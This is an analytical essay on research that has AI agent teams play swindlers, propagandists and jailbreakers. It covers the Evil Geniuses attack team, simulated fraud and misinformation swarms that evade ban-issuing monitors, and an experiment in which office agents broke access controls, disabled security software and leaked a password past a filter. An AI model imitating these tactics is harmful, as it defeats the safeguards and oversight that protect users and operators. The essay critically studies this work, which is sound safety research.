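# Simulating teams of malicious AI agents for safety research: justification, risks, containment and disclosure

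## What it means to simulate a team of malicious AI agents

A simulated malicious team is a group of AI programs that researchers instruct to act as wrongdoers, in order to learn how such teams behave and how to defend against them. The programs might play swindlers, propagandists or hackers. They exchange messages, divide up the work and produce plans, scripts or, in some studies, working attacks inside a test environment. The idea comes from red teaming, the military practice of having one's own people play the enemy, and the software is adapted from systems that let language models cooperate on office work. The ethical difficulty is that a real wrongdoer may be able to use what a successful simulation produces.

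### Agents, roles and teams

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict which words come next. This lets it answer questions, write code and hold a conversation, but on its own it only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to memory and to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a program that runs code, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its role, tools and memory. The same scaffold can work with different models, so its owner can replace an older model with a newer one.

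People use the word "agent" loosely. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complains that most of them assume everyone else shares their definition. He praises the AI company Anthropic for stating one. Under Anthropic's definition, the model in an agent directs its own steps and use of tools, while a programmer sets the steps of a "workflow" in advance. Researchers who study agent teams use the word less strictly, and many of the agents they describe would count as parts of a workflow under Anthropic's definition.

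*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual software company that is a harmless example of a simulated team. A user requests a program, such as a game of Gomoku (five in a row on a board), and the company works through design, coding and testing in a fixed order. *Think-on-Process* (2024), which uses the same system, lists seven roles: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. Only two agents talk at a time, with one giving instructions and the other answering until they agree. The chief executive and the chief technology officer settle the design. Once the programmer has written the code, a reviewer checks it for faults such as endless loops, and after the corrections the system runs the program to see whether it works. The scaffold passes only the agreed result of each phase to the next, not the conversation,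 so later agents have less text to read.

An agent's role is set by a few sentences of instruction, with no extra training. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reprints the instructions for the chief executive role, which give the model its title, tell it that it and its colleague share an interest in finishing the customer's task, and list duties such as deciding on policy and strategy. The scaffold puts these instructions before the conversation, along with the available tools, the rules for communication and the conditions for stopping. Qian and colleagues needed the communication rules because, without them, agents swap roles, repeat instructions or send empty replies.

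*OrgAgent* (2026) continues this pattern by giving its agents company positions, including chief compliance officer, and runs the same set of agents under different organisational structures. An agent team is several agents with assigned roles that exchange messages to pursue a shared goal. That goal can be anything, so the scaffold that runs a software firm could also run a fraud ring if somebody wrote the roles that way and the model complied.

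### Red teaming

Red teaming means playing a system's adversary in order to make its owner or the public safer. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team attacked and a blue team defended. In *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, an interview in The Parallax about his book on red teaming, the security scholar Micah Zenko explains that the colour red came from the Soviet Red Army.

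*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), a RAND Corporation memorandum for the US Air Force, describes one of these exercises in detail. The game was set during a crisis in northern Europe in 1966. A RED team played the Soviet Union, a BLUE team played the United States and Norway, and a CONTROL team represented every other country. RED and BLUE went to separate rooms for about an hour to write contingency plans, then returned and revealed them, and CONTROL ruled on what would have happened. The teams then repeated the process. Play took two afternoons, and the whole exercise, including preparation, took about a month.

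Averch and Lavin valued the game for producing questions and hypotheses that other kinds of analysis could then test. They did not believe it could forecast anything. They wrote that no game reproduces the emotions or surprises of a real crisis, and that the players know far less than the foreign officials they impersonate. Their modest view of what a game can do is worth keeping in mind when the players are language models.

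By 2003, when the Pentagon's advisers on the Defense Science Board published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, the term "red team" had broadened to include devil's advocates and other in-house critics as well as stand-in enemies. The board's model of success was a US Navy programme that had been looking since the early 1970s for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The Navy's own submarine hunters were what the board called a "shadow" customer for the programme's findings. The research was dual-use, meaning it served both defenders and attackers, who in this case worked for the same navy.

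The practice spread from the military to computer security. The US standards institute NIST defines a red team as a group with authority to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, WTOP (2026) reports. The practice then spread to language models, at first without much organisation. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the months after ChatGPT appeared. They concluded that the activity was manual and non-malicious, sought out limits, and relied on a team effort.

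A simulated malicious team is still "non-malicious", at least in the researchers' purpose, but it is no longer "manual". Zenko would have been sceptical of that change. In The Parallax he judged machines less devious than people, though he was talking about scanners that look for known flaws. He also said that some excellent defenders are useless on a red team because they cannot imagine harming their colleagues. Simulating a malicious team is an attempt to use software in the attacker's role, which those defenders cannot fill.

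When a red team attacks a company's network, the company has asked for the attack and receives the findings. A simulation in which a gang of agents defrauds the inhabitants of an invented town has no such client to give permission. The work has to be done for the public's safety, though no member of the public has agreed to it.

### Four kinds of study

Agents do harm on the screen in four rather different kinds of study, and it is easy to cite one as evidence about another.

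In some studies, a team of agents devises attacks on another AI system. In the Evil Geniuses study, agents wrote attacks against other agent teams. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) is another example. It simulates a society of a hundred agents with everyday specialities such as finance, food and music. In each round, a separate agent writes a scenario meant to bring out unsafe behaviour in one or more of them, another directs the scene, a panel of judges scores what happened, and another agent summarises the weaknesses so that the next scenario can target them. The researchers ran four different models through the same scaffold.

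They measured an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which the tested system produced the harmful result, under a stated definition of success. The rate depends on that definition. In one series of runs against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the judges scored 56.1 percent of the tested agents as unsafe, while 70 percent of the scenarios had at least one unsafe agent. Someone who leaves out the definition could quote either figure as the success rate.

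In another kind of study, a team of agents plays swindlers or propagandists in a simulated society, set on an imitation social network or market. Other agents stand in for the people the team targets and for bystanders.

Other teams carry out technical attacks on a test network. The agents have tools that run commands, and they succeed if they get into one of the working computers that the researchers have set aside as targets. This involves much less pretence than the simulated town, because any intrusion is real even though the agents were assigned the role of intruder.

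Finally, agents doing ordinary work sometimes cause harm that nobody asked for. A researcher gives them bookkeeping or customer service, with no malicious role, and watches for trouble. Verma and colleagues point out that harmful behaviour can arise without malicious intent, for instance when a model makes up a fact. Such harm can also appear in a study that was looking for something else. An illustration in *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* shows one agent giving away a dangerous procedure, the risk in the scenario, while its partner starts to reason about deceiving others, a risk the scenario did not include.

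Only the attack-writing team, the simulated wrongdoers and the network intruders are simulations of malice, because only in those cases does the harmful aim come from the researchers. "Malice" here describes the agents' assigned role and does not imply anything about the model's inner state. A swindler agent that swindles is following its instructions, so a high score shows capability, meaning what a system can do when told to. The score is not evidence of propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when not told to, such as whether a bookkeeping agent will steal.

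The scenario-writing agent in the kaleidoscopic study is a borderline case. Its job is to make other agents fail, which is some way from playing a criminal, but it still counts as a simulation because the researchers built it to bring about unsafe behaviour and rewarded it for doing so. The difference between simulating malice and observing working agents also matters ethically. Researchers who simulate malice owe an explanation of why, because they deliberately elicit harm that observers may only come across by accident.

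### Plans, acts and fictions

How much harm a simulated team can do by itself depends on what its agents are connected to. A team that can only write needs someone else to carry out its plans, but a team with an email account, a browser or a command line can act on them itself. RED and BLUE in the RAND game only wrote down their next moves. CONTROL then decided the consequences, and no real ships moved. When a team can act, safety depends on containment, the measures that keep a simulation's actions and products from reaching people and systems outside it.

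Planning and acting are harder to separate with software than with ships. A program is text that a computer can run. An attack on a language model is often text too, and sending it is enough to use it. A team with no dangerous tools can therefore leave behind a file that someone else could use to do harm.

A second distinction, between a fictional setting and a fictional product, causes more confusion. A simulation with invented characters can still produce things that work outside it. The software company's chief executive, office and staff are made up, but it produced a Gomoku game that people can play. In tests by Qian and colleagues, 88 percent of the company's programs compiled and ran. Similarly, a simulated gang with invented victims can write a fraud script that someone could use on real people.

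That claim depends partly on the word "workable". Only 56 percent of the same programs were free of placeholders for code that the agents had never written, and a criminal plan by agents may have similar holes. Someone competent has to examine the plan to find out, because knowing that the agents were playing a part doesn't settle the question.

In a crime novel, the setting and characters are invented, and usually so is the method of the crime, because the novelist only has to convince a reader. A burglar may open a safe in half a sentence, without any detail that would help someone break into a bank. If a chapter did contain a correct and complete method, it would be a set of instructions even though it was part of a novel.

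A war game is closer to real operations, because the crisis is hypothetical but the plans may be ones that somebody intends to use. The Defense Science Board recalls that on 1 May 1942 the headquarters of the Japanese Combined Fleet began four days of war games. The fleets were counters on a table, but the games tested operations that the navy was about to attempt at Midway and beyond. American naval games between 1923 and 1935 showed that aircraft carriers could operate on their own, which influenced what the Navy later bought.

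In a simulation, a team of agents might write a telephone script for defrauding a pensioner who exists only as a four-line description. Nobody loses money during the run, and if an agent playing the victim falls for the script, that tells us little about whether a person would. But the script is more like a war plan than a novel, because it could be used on many real people. Anyone who wanted to use it would only have to change the name, and they could still do so after the researchers had switched the agents off.

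The people who build these teams deliberately make something harmful in the hope that others will be safer for it. Under what conditions is it right to build such a team?

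## The Evil Geniuses study: design, results and the decision to publish

In November 2023 Yu Tian and four colleagues built a team of malicious AI agents, used it to attack other agents and posted the results as a preprint called *Evil Geniuses*. They described their method as a "virtual chat-powered evil plan development team". They included a paragraph explaining why they thought it right to publish everything, but left it out of the new version they posted three months later.

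The study attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so its numbers should not be taken to describe current systems. Later researchers still cite it for the idea that agents do more harm together than alone. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lists it among studies in which collaboration between agents amplifies attacks. The paper is therefore still worth examining, though the evidence for that idea is weaker than the percentages suggest.

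### Three agents and three targets

The team had three members. A writer drafted an attack prompt, a reviewer judged whether the draft suited its target, and a tester checked whether it produced anything harmful. Tian and colleagues called the exchange a red-blue exercise, a term from war games.

The Evil Geniuses study targeted three frameworks, which are ready-made software for running a team of agents. In CAMEL, agents play roles with each other until they finish a task. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company. The study examined ChatDev, which has seven roles, most closely.

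Tian and colleagues asked whether the number of agents matters, whether an agent's role matters, and whether it is worse to attack a whole system or one agent inside it. To test the effect of the number of agents, they wrote a fixed attack template by hand and tried it on the frameworks and on the bare models. They used the Evil Geniuses team's prompts only for the questions about role and level of attack. The paper's most striking comparison comes from the handwritten template, although the paper is named after the team.

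The test set was 72 harmful requests in 12 categories, with between five and ten requests in each. Financial crime, fake news and malicious code are among the categories, and so is "AI Rebellion". Tian and colleagues scored the results under three definitions of success: the system did not refuse, it produced something partly harmful, or it produced something fully harmful. These are the counts for the fixed template, worked back from the published percentages:

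| Target, out of 72 requests | Did not refuse | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 64 | 30 | 11 |
| CAMEL with GPT-3.5 | 68 | 25 | 21 |
| MetaGPT with GPT-3.5 | 71 | 34 | 23 |
| ChatDev with GPT-3.5 | 71 | 37 | 29 |
| GPT-4 alone | 44 | 22 | 15 |
| ChatDev with GPT-4 | 63 | 31 | 28 |

Fully harmful answers rose from 15.28 percent for GPT-3.5 alone to 40.28 percent for ChatDev. With GPT-4, they rose from 20.83 to 38.89 percent. By the loosest definition, the GPT-3.5 increase was much smaller, from 64 to 71 percent, because the model alone already answered most requests and the main difference was in the content of the answers.

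Some of the conclusions Tian and colleagues drew from these figures don't hold up. They wrote that partly and fully harmful rates were both higher for the agent frameworks than for GPT-3.5 alone, but CAMEL gave 25 partly harmful answers against the bare model's 30. They also noticed that a larger share of ChatDev's non-refusals were fully harmful with GPT-4 (28 of 63) than with GPT-3.5 (29 of 71), and suggested that more sophisticated models could produce more harmful information. But the GPT-4 version gave one fewer fully harmful answer, and the share rose because it refused more often.

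In newer studies, too, an attack that counts as a success may produce nothing harmful. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) warns that a low refusal rate means less explicit rejection and should not be read as an equivalent rate of successful harmful answers. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), an automated swarm had a "technical success" rate of 60.9 percent against GPT-4o and 40.0 percent against Claude Sonnet 4, but the rates of effective harm were 45.8 percent and zero. The Claude responses counted as technical successes were harmless reinterpretations of the request, educational text with caveats, or outright refusals. Anyone quoting *Evil Geniuses* should therefore use the figures in the last column of the table and say which column they come from.

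### Is it the number of agents?

Chance is the easiest rival explanation to check. With only 72 requests, each percentage could differ noticeably from the rate in a much larger set of similar requests. The 95 percent interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples) is about 9 to 25 percent for 11 out of 72, and about 30 to 52 percent for 29 out of 72. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the GPT-3.5 result.

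The GPT-4 result is less certain. The intervals are about 13 to 32 percent for the model alone and 28 to 50 percent for ChatDev, which overlap slightly. The gap is 18 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 33, so it probably isn't zero but could be small. All of these calculations treat the requests as a random sample of the harmful things people might ask for, but the researchers chose the requests, which adds uncertainty that the intervals don't include.

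The three frameworks in the middle of the table are not enough to show that harm rises with the number of agents. Their counts of harmful answers do increase, from 21 to 23 to 29, but the gap between CAMEL and ChatDev is only eight answers, and its interval runs from about minus 4 to plus 27 points.

ChatDev probably produced more harm than the bare model under the same template, but this comparison doesn't show that its seven agents were the cause, because the two systems differ in other ways too. ChatDev has its own role instructions, a fixed order of phases, a review stage and many more calls to the model. It also delivers a program with documentation, while the bare model delivers an answer in a chat. A longer and more finished product has more room for harmful content no matter how many agents worked on it, and one agent going through the same phases by itself might have done just as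 much damage.

Tian and colleagues suggested three reasons for the rise: agents with different roles differ in how vulnerable they are, a system that holds many conversations is exposed to the attack many times, and one agent's failure can set off others, which they called a butterfly effect. Any of these might be right, but testing them would require changing only the number of agents while keeping the model, requests, output format and number of calls the same.

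### What the three-agent team achieved

When Tian and colleagues aimed their own prompts at ChatDev's individual agents, 67 of 72 requests (93.06 percent) were not refused and 20 (27.78 percent) ended in full harm. The hand-written template led to full harm in 29 cases, but it was aimed at the whole system, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

In the table for the team's attacks on the whole system, the ChatDev figures are 98.61, 51.38 and 40.28 percent, exactly the same as those for the fixed template. Two different attacks may have happened to score identically on all three measures, or one set of runs may have ended up in both tables. Until someone clears this up, the agent-level figures are the safer record of what the team could do.

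Attacks on the chief product officer led to full harm on 15 requests, compared with 13 for the chief technology officer, 12 for the chief executive, one for the programmer and none for the reviewer. Tian and colleagues concluded that an agent's influence is directly proportional to its rank, but the chief executive's third place fits that conclusion poorly. A larger problem is that ChatDev's agents work in sequence, with the executives speaking early and the reviewer late, so the effect of rank is hard to separate from the effect of speaking order. A junior agent that spoke first might have as much influence as any executive. Tian and colleagues partly recognised this when they observed that an attack on the final stages has little effect because the earlier stages have already finished.

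They also ran an ablation, which means removing one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. The complete team avoided a refusal from ChatDev on 93.06 percent of requests. Without the reviewer this fell to 76.39 percent, without the tester to 47.22, and with the writer working alone to 40.28. Against GPT-4 by itself the same four set-ups scored 68.06, 61.11, 44.44 and 37.50 percent. (Two of the figures for GPT-3.5, 97.50 and 52.88 percent, cannot be shares of 72 requests, since no whole number out of 72 gives either one. They may be slips or come from another question set.)

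The tester clearly helped, since a writer that learns whether its last draft worked will do better than one that doesn't. But a single agent could also write a draft, test it and try again, and the ablation does not include that case. Feedback can also reward the wrong thing. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, the swarm raised its technical success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.7 to 46.7 percent over 15 generations, but the improvement brought no effective harm.

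### The same question on newer models

There appear to be no public reviewers' comments on *Evil Geniuses* and no replication of it on newer models. Promptfoo's *Autonomous Agent Jailbreak*, an entry in a software vendor's catalogue of attacks, lists independent reproduction as not documented, though a vendor's catalogue is weak evidence. Some 2026 studies address a similar question with other systems.

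Ying and colleagues gave 49 hazardous tasks to six models, first as single agents and then as pairs of agents. In each pair, a principal received the task and could delegate it to a subordinate running on the same model. The number of tasks carried out in full rose from 15 to 38 for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 7 to 31 for Qwen3-Max, from 11 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 12 to 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell from 12 to 10 for Kimi K2.5 and from 10 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's principal refused 35 of the 49 tasks outright. Adding a second agent does not always increase harm, because it also adds another point at which a task can be refused.

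Ying and colleagues attribute the increases to the structure of the interaction, since the model stayed the same. But their comparison is also confounded, because the principal's instructions put it under performance pressure, such as a deadline or high stakes, and the single agent's did not. When the researchers removed the pressure and retested two of the models, DeepSeek's count fell from 38 to 23, while GPT-5's rose from 18 to 20. Removing the pressure therefore eliminated 15 of DeepSeek's 23 extra tasks. The remaining rise, from 15 to 23 out of 49, could be due to chance.

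In another test, the researchers warned the principal that it would be held responsible for its subordinate's actions. The number of tasks completed fell to 11 for DeepSeek and rose to 26 for GPT-5. Across these versions, a pair of DeepSeek agents completed 11, 23 or 38 of the same tasks, depending on one agent's instructions. If instructions alone can change the result this much, comparing ChatDev with a bare model provides little evidence about the effect of having seven agents.

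In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that passes work to an executor. They separated three factors that usually change together in this kind of comparison: the wording of the request, what the planner does with it, and how the executor's instructions describe the planner's output. Across 30 harmful scenarios, the combined factors raised compliance by 30 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21 for DeepSeek, did not change it for GPT-4o-mini, and lowered it by 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

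The net effect for GPT-4o-mini was about zero because the change of wording raised compliance by 21 points and the planner lowered it by 23. The planner lowered compliance only when it refused, in which case the executor complied 6.3 percent of the time. When the planner produced a list of steps, the executor complied 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent with no planner. Liu and colleagues report that different automated judges agreed only moderately, and that none of the twelve separate effects in the main set remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that the overall effect of a multi-agent pipeline isn't a stable property of its architecture.

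Other researchers disagree. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of computer-using agents, found that putting a model into a multi-agent framework consistently raised the attack success rate above that of the same model used alone. The researchers call this a fundamental flaw of the multi-agent system itself. The finding deserves weight because it covers several frameworks and much newer models than GPT-4, but blaming the multi-agent system itself goes too far. *AgentHazard* (2026), which also tested computer-using agents, found that the same model behaved quite differently from one framework to another. It attributes this to system prompts, tool handling, execution order and permissions, which vary between frameworks whether or not they contain several agents.

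Putting a model into agent software can make it more harmful, and it did in many of these tests. *Evil Geniuses* was an early sign of this effect, but none of these studies has shown that the number of agents causes it.

### The ethics statement

Near the end of the first version, Tian and colleagues included a one-paragraph ethics statement. They conceded that attackers could use the method against commercial services to generate toxic content or leak private data, but believed that "a full disclosure of the present work is appropriate". Full disclosure means publishing a weakness or attack method openly and immediately. They argued that exploring the weaknesses of large models was all the more important because researchers were concentrating on improving performance. They also argued that early publication could be "an effective defense against abuse", because red teams would be able to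 use the method in advance.

The first of these is a good reason to do the research but a much weaker reason to release all of it. A paper that described the weakness and gave the success rates but withheld the working prompt would have drawn attention to the problem just as well.

The second argument depends on whether defenders get a head start. A public preprint reaches defenders and attackers on the same day, so defenders gain only if they are quicker to use it or if somebody repairs the weakness. OpenAI, which makes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the maintainers of the three frameworks were best placed to repair it, but the statement does not mention telling them first. Tian and colleagues may well have done so, but readers cannot know, and whether early publication protects anyone depends heavily on whether they did. They also did not consider any option between releasing everything and releasing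 nothing, such as sharing the prompt privately with other researchers.

The paper proposes filters aimed at the roles in an agent system, safety training designed for agents as well as single models, and filters that can check programs and images as well as chat text. The case for early publication would have been far stronger if the researchers had built and tested one defence.

The statement in *Evil Geniuses* also leaves out the best argument for publishing. Elsewhere, the paper mentions WormGPT, FraudGPT and DarkGPT, language models that security researchers had already found tailored for criminal use. If attackers had those, one more prompt aimed at GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might have added very little to what they could already do. Outsiders could have checked that claim about uplift. Instead, the statement mentions the danger and dismisses it without estimating its size.

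Ying and colleagues were no more forthcoming in 2026. Their ethics statement describes controlled settings, logging and good intentions. It doesn't mention notifying the companies whose models they tested, or discuss what an attacker might learn from the paper.

*Evil Geniuses* prints a complete attack prompt in an appendix, and this is the part of the paper that most needed a justification. The tables, the results by role and the ablation would still hold if the prompt had been left out. Printing it has real scientific value because it helps others repeat the experiment exactly. Almost three years later, there is still no sign that anyone has done so, and people with other purposes have been able to read the appendix the whole time.

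The appendix of the February 2024 version still contains a complete attack prompt, but the paper no longer includes the ethics statement. Tian and colleagues may have cut the statement to fit a conference's format or because they had stopped believing it. Cutting it did not reduce the risk, and it left the release of the prompt without a stated reason.

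## What simulated malice can and cannot show about real agents

The agents in the Evil Geniuses study wrote attacks because Tian and colleagues told them to. Any study that assigns agents criminal roles can show capability and obedience, but not propensity, meaning how likely the agents are to act maliciously without being told to, because the researchers supplied the criminal aim.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, urge caution about safety tests built on role-play because a bad result may reflect either how the model tends to behave at work or its obedience to a fictional character. They add that models can reason about being tested and may behave differently when they do. An agent playing a swindler might cheat more because it recognises that its victims are invented, or less because it recognises that it is being watched.

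### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People use these simulations to support three claims: that a team of AI agents can carry out a given crime, that criminals who used such a team would succeed, and that agents would commit the crime without being asked.

One success, confirmed by someone competent, is enough to show that a team can do something. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another researcher might succeed with better-written roles.

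Whether criminals would succeed with such a team depends on the models, but also on how real victims respond, how well a platform's defences work, and whether the team does better or costs less than existing swindlers. Testing this directly would mean deceiving people for money, which partly explains why researchers have models play the victims.

To show that agents would do harm unasked, researchers have to test them without assigning a criminal role. They need to give the agents an ordinary task that can be completed honestly and count how often the agents do harm anyway. They also need comparison runs that change one thing at a time, because otherwise they can't tell a general tendency from a reaction to one odd sentence in the instructions.

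An agent's skill at a harmful task is a poor measure of how likely it is to attempt it. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents under pressure choose dangerous tools, found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its propensity for unsafe behaviour.

### False news and fake reviews

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, placed a group of malicious agents in OASIS, a social network simulator in which language models act as the users. The standard set-up had 900 honest agents and 100 malicious ones, and each agent had on average a 2 percent chance of acting at any step. Most runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

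In one setting, the malicious agents spread false stories drawn from FakeNewsNet, a collection of news articles and real social media reactions to them. In the other, the malicious agents were dishonest sellers and their accomplices in an online shop. The researchers counted honest users' likes, reposts and approving comments on the malicious users' posts, and measured the dishonest sellers' sales and profits.

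Ren and colleagues compared a group of agents whose leader assigned the tasks with a leaderless group whose members watched and copied one another. The leaderless group did more harm in both settings. The researchers attribute this to its members trying many kinds of behaviour, while agents under a leader came to act alike.

The number of malicious agents also mattered, though the paper gives two accounts of how. In the introduction, Ren and colleagues report that adding one malicious agent reduced misinformation, while adding more than ten increased it significantly. They held the total number of malicious interactions constant, so the difference shouldn't come from larger groups being more active. They guess that a lone agent keeps feeding the recommendation system the content it prefers and neglects the rest, while a varied group pushes many stories at once.

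In the detailed results, likes, comments and reposts rise steadily from 1 malicious agent to 100, with smaller gains at the upper end. Both accounts can be true if the fall comes between no malicious agents and one. But the study's stated measure counts only reactions to malicious users' posts, which don't exist without malicious users, so it's unclear what the single agent reduced, and the steady rise is the safer finding to quote.

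Ren and colleagues also tried three defences: advising honest agents about misinformation in advance, putting warning labels on every malicious post halfway through a run, and using a detector built on GPT-4 to ban suspicious accounts. The labels worked best. False stories spread more slowly and the dishonest sellers' profits stopped growing, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that traditional interventions fail because agents adapt. However, the labelling was perfect, which no real platform could achieve.

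The detector was 94.7 percent accurate on the second check and 91.3 percent accurate on the tenth. These figures are less impressive than they look, because only one account in ten was initially malicious and a detector that banned nobody would have started at 90 percent.

Agents did change their behaviour after the labels appeared, writing many more new posts in more careful language. After bans, the remaining agents imitated honest users, and the detector caught a shrinking share of them. Ren and colleagues write that the group's patterns "emerge without explicit programming", which may well be true of the particular tactics. But the researchers supplied the aim of escaping detection in the instructions they gave agents after a ban. They also told the malicious agents, in general terms, how the recommendation system chose posts. The study therefore shows that a small model can become harder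 to detect when it is instructed to avoid detection.

### The fraud study

Several of the same researchers then studied fraud. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added private messages to OASIS so that a fraud could progress from a public post through a private conversation to a request for money. They covered 28 kinds of fraud, including bad investments, false job offers, invented debts and sham charities. A typical run had 10 malicious agents and 100 honest ones. They tested 16 models as the malicious agents and used Qwen-2.5-32B for all the honest ones.

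The researchers measured the share of honest agents who had lost money by the end of the simulation, and the share of private conversations between swindlers and honest agents that ended in fraud. DeepSeek-R1 did the most damage, defrauding 41 percent of the honest agents and succeeding in 60.2 percent of conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 was more persuasive in private, succeeding in 76.5 percent of conversations, but defrauded only 17 percent of the honest agents. DeepSeek-R1's agents reached more honest agents because they were so active in public, where they wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 for GPT-4o's agents.

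At the low end of the scale, six models defrauded between 2 and 4 percent of the honest agents, although none of their private conversations succeeded. This is puzzling because money changes hands in private in the simulation, and it suggests that differences of a few percentage points mean little.

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, mostly did the openly criminal work they were given and almost never refused. Llama-3.1-405B often chose to do nothing, but among the others, even the most cautious, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 0.3 percent of the time. This is the study's most secure finding because it doesn't depend on who plays the victims.

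Ren and colleagues also ran the swindler agents based on DeepSeek-R1 with and without a private channel for sharing information and planning. Without it, the share of honest agents defrauded fell from 41 to 17 percent, and the share of conversations in which the fraud succeeded fell from 60.2 to 35 percent. The number of agents stayed the same, so this is a cleaner test of teamwork than the comparison between ChatDev and a bare model in *Evil Geniuses*.

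For the defences, the researchers used DeepSeek-V3 as the main swindler:

| Defence | Honest agents defrauded | Conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All honest agents encouraged to share warnings | 2% | 12.5% |

The monitor never banned an honest agent and caught about three-quarters of the malicious ones. Sharing warnings worked nearly as well when only half of the honest agents took part.

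Ren and colleagues call the rise from 45.8 to 50 percent under warning labels a "dangerous signal" that the swindlers can adapt. But the rise is probably based on very few conversations. A rate of 45.8 percent is what 11 successes in 24 conversations would give, and one more success would raise it to 50 percent. The apparent benefit of the labels is also doubtful. In the paper's various tables, the same swindlers facing the same honest model with no defence defrauded 11, 12 or 15 percent of the population, so a fall from 15 to 10 percent could be ordinary variation. The effects of banning and sharing warnings are too large to be explained this way.

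### How far simulated victims stand in for people

The success rates in the same paper are hard to apply to people because they depended heavily on which model played the honest users. Ren and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3 as the swindler and changed only that model. Fraud was the outcome in 45.8 percent of conversations with Qwen-2.5-32B, 9.8 percent with the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and zero percent with DeepSeek-V3 itself.

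Ren and colleagues plausibly conclude that stronger models resist fraud better. DeepSeek-V3 may also have found the fraudulent posts easier to recognize because it had written them. Either way, the success rate depends on the victim at least as much as on the swindler. The study doesn't show whether people are more like Qwen-2.5-32B or DeepSeek-V3, and some people would surely do worse than either.

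The researchers gave each honest agent a gender, an age between 18 and 65 and a set of personality scores, so the sample leaves out people over 65. The simulation also leaves out much of what happens to a person during a fraud, since an agent has no savings to lose and can't hang up and ask a relative whether the caller sounds right.

Models may also react to warnings differently from people. In the collusion study, the label on a false post advised users not to like, share or comment on it. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so part of the label's effect may have been obedience, whereas people often ignore official notices.

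Longer conversations made the simulated victims easier to defraud. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8 percent of conversations limited to 5 rounds and 60.2 percent of those that could run to 40. A person might become easier to defraud as trust grows, whereas a language model might give less weight to early grounds for suspicion as the text gets longer. Success rates would rise either way, but a defence against one cause might not work against the other.

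The fraud rate also depends on the proportion of malicious agents. When the researchers kept 10 malicious agents and increased the honest population from 100 to 200 and then 500, the share of honest agents defrauded fell from 12 to 7.5 to 1.4 percent, or about 12, 15 and 7 victims. Much of the fall is dilution, since ten agents can hold only a limited number of conversations. It would be a mistake to apply the 12 percent rate to a platform with millions of users.

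Researchers could check some of this against FakeNewsNet, which records how real users engaged with its stories, by testing whether simulated users favour the same ones. Ren and colleagues' results don't include this comparison. Until someone makes it, both studies are best used as sources of hypotheses, as Averch and Lavin recommended for war games. One hypothesis is that monitoring account behaviour stops more fraud than labelling posts. A platform could test this on its own records.

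Both studies show that ordinary models will accept malicious tasks and can divide up the work, but neither gives much support to the claim that criminals would succeed with such a team. A prudent platform might prepare for such teams, but it shouldn't use the simulated success rates to forecast its losses.

### Agents with ordinary jobs

*Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) describes an experiment by Irregular, a security lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents were not given a criminal role. They worked for a fictional firm called MegaCorp, which had a real network of servers and applications. Their three office jobs were looking up information in the firm's internal documents, storing files on a backup server, and drafting social media posts. Their standing instructions didn't mention security or hacking. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'*,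 the agents ran on publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In some runs, an agent looking for a document reported that it wasn't allowed in. Its managing agent refused to accept that answer, and the first agent then broke through the access controls. The backup agent disabled the server's security software to complete a download. When two agents were drafting a post, one talked the other out of its objections, and they got a password past a filter meant to prevent leaks.

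None of these agents had orders to attack anything, so the experiment can show something about their propensity to attack that the fraud and collusion studies cannot. But it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is, because Irregular saw it in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but gives no counts and doesn't say which models were responsible. In Irregular's full report, the agents refused to publish the password in most runs, and the backup agent was likely to stop when the security software intervened.

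Two of the three jobs also involved a wrongdoer from the start. A simulated attacker asked the backup agent for the file, which was malware, and a malicious user requested the post containing the password. The agents chose how to carry out these requests, but the attacker and the user had set the goals. The third job, the document search, began with a plain question from an employee.

The instructions are open to objection because they urged the agents to persist, and that pressure may have led them to cut corners, as it can with employees. The lead agent in the document search was supposed to be a "strong manager" who wouldn't settle for a refusal, and the backup agent's instructions stressed urgency. Irregular replies that developers commonly write such encouragement because it helps agents finish their work. That's fair, but Irregular reports no runs without the encouragement, so we can't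 tell from its experiment how much difference it made.

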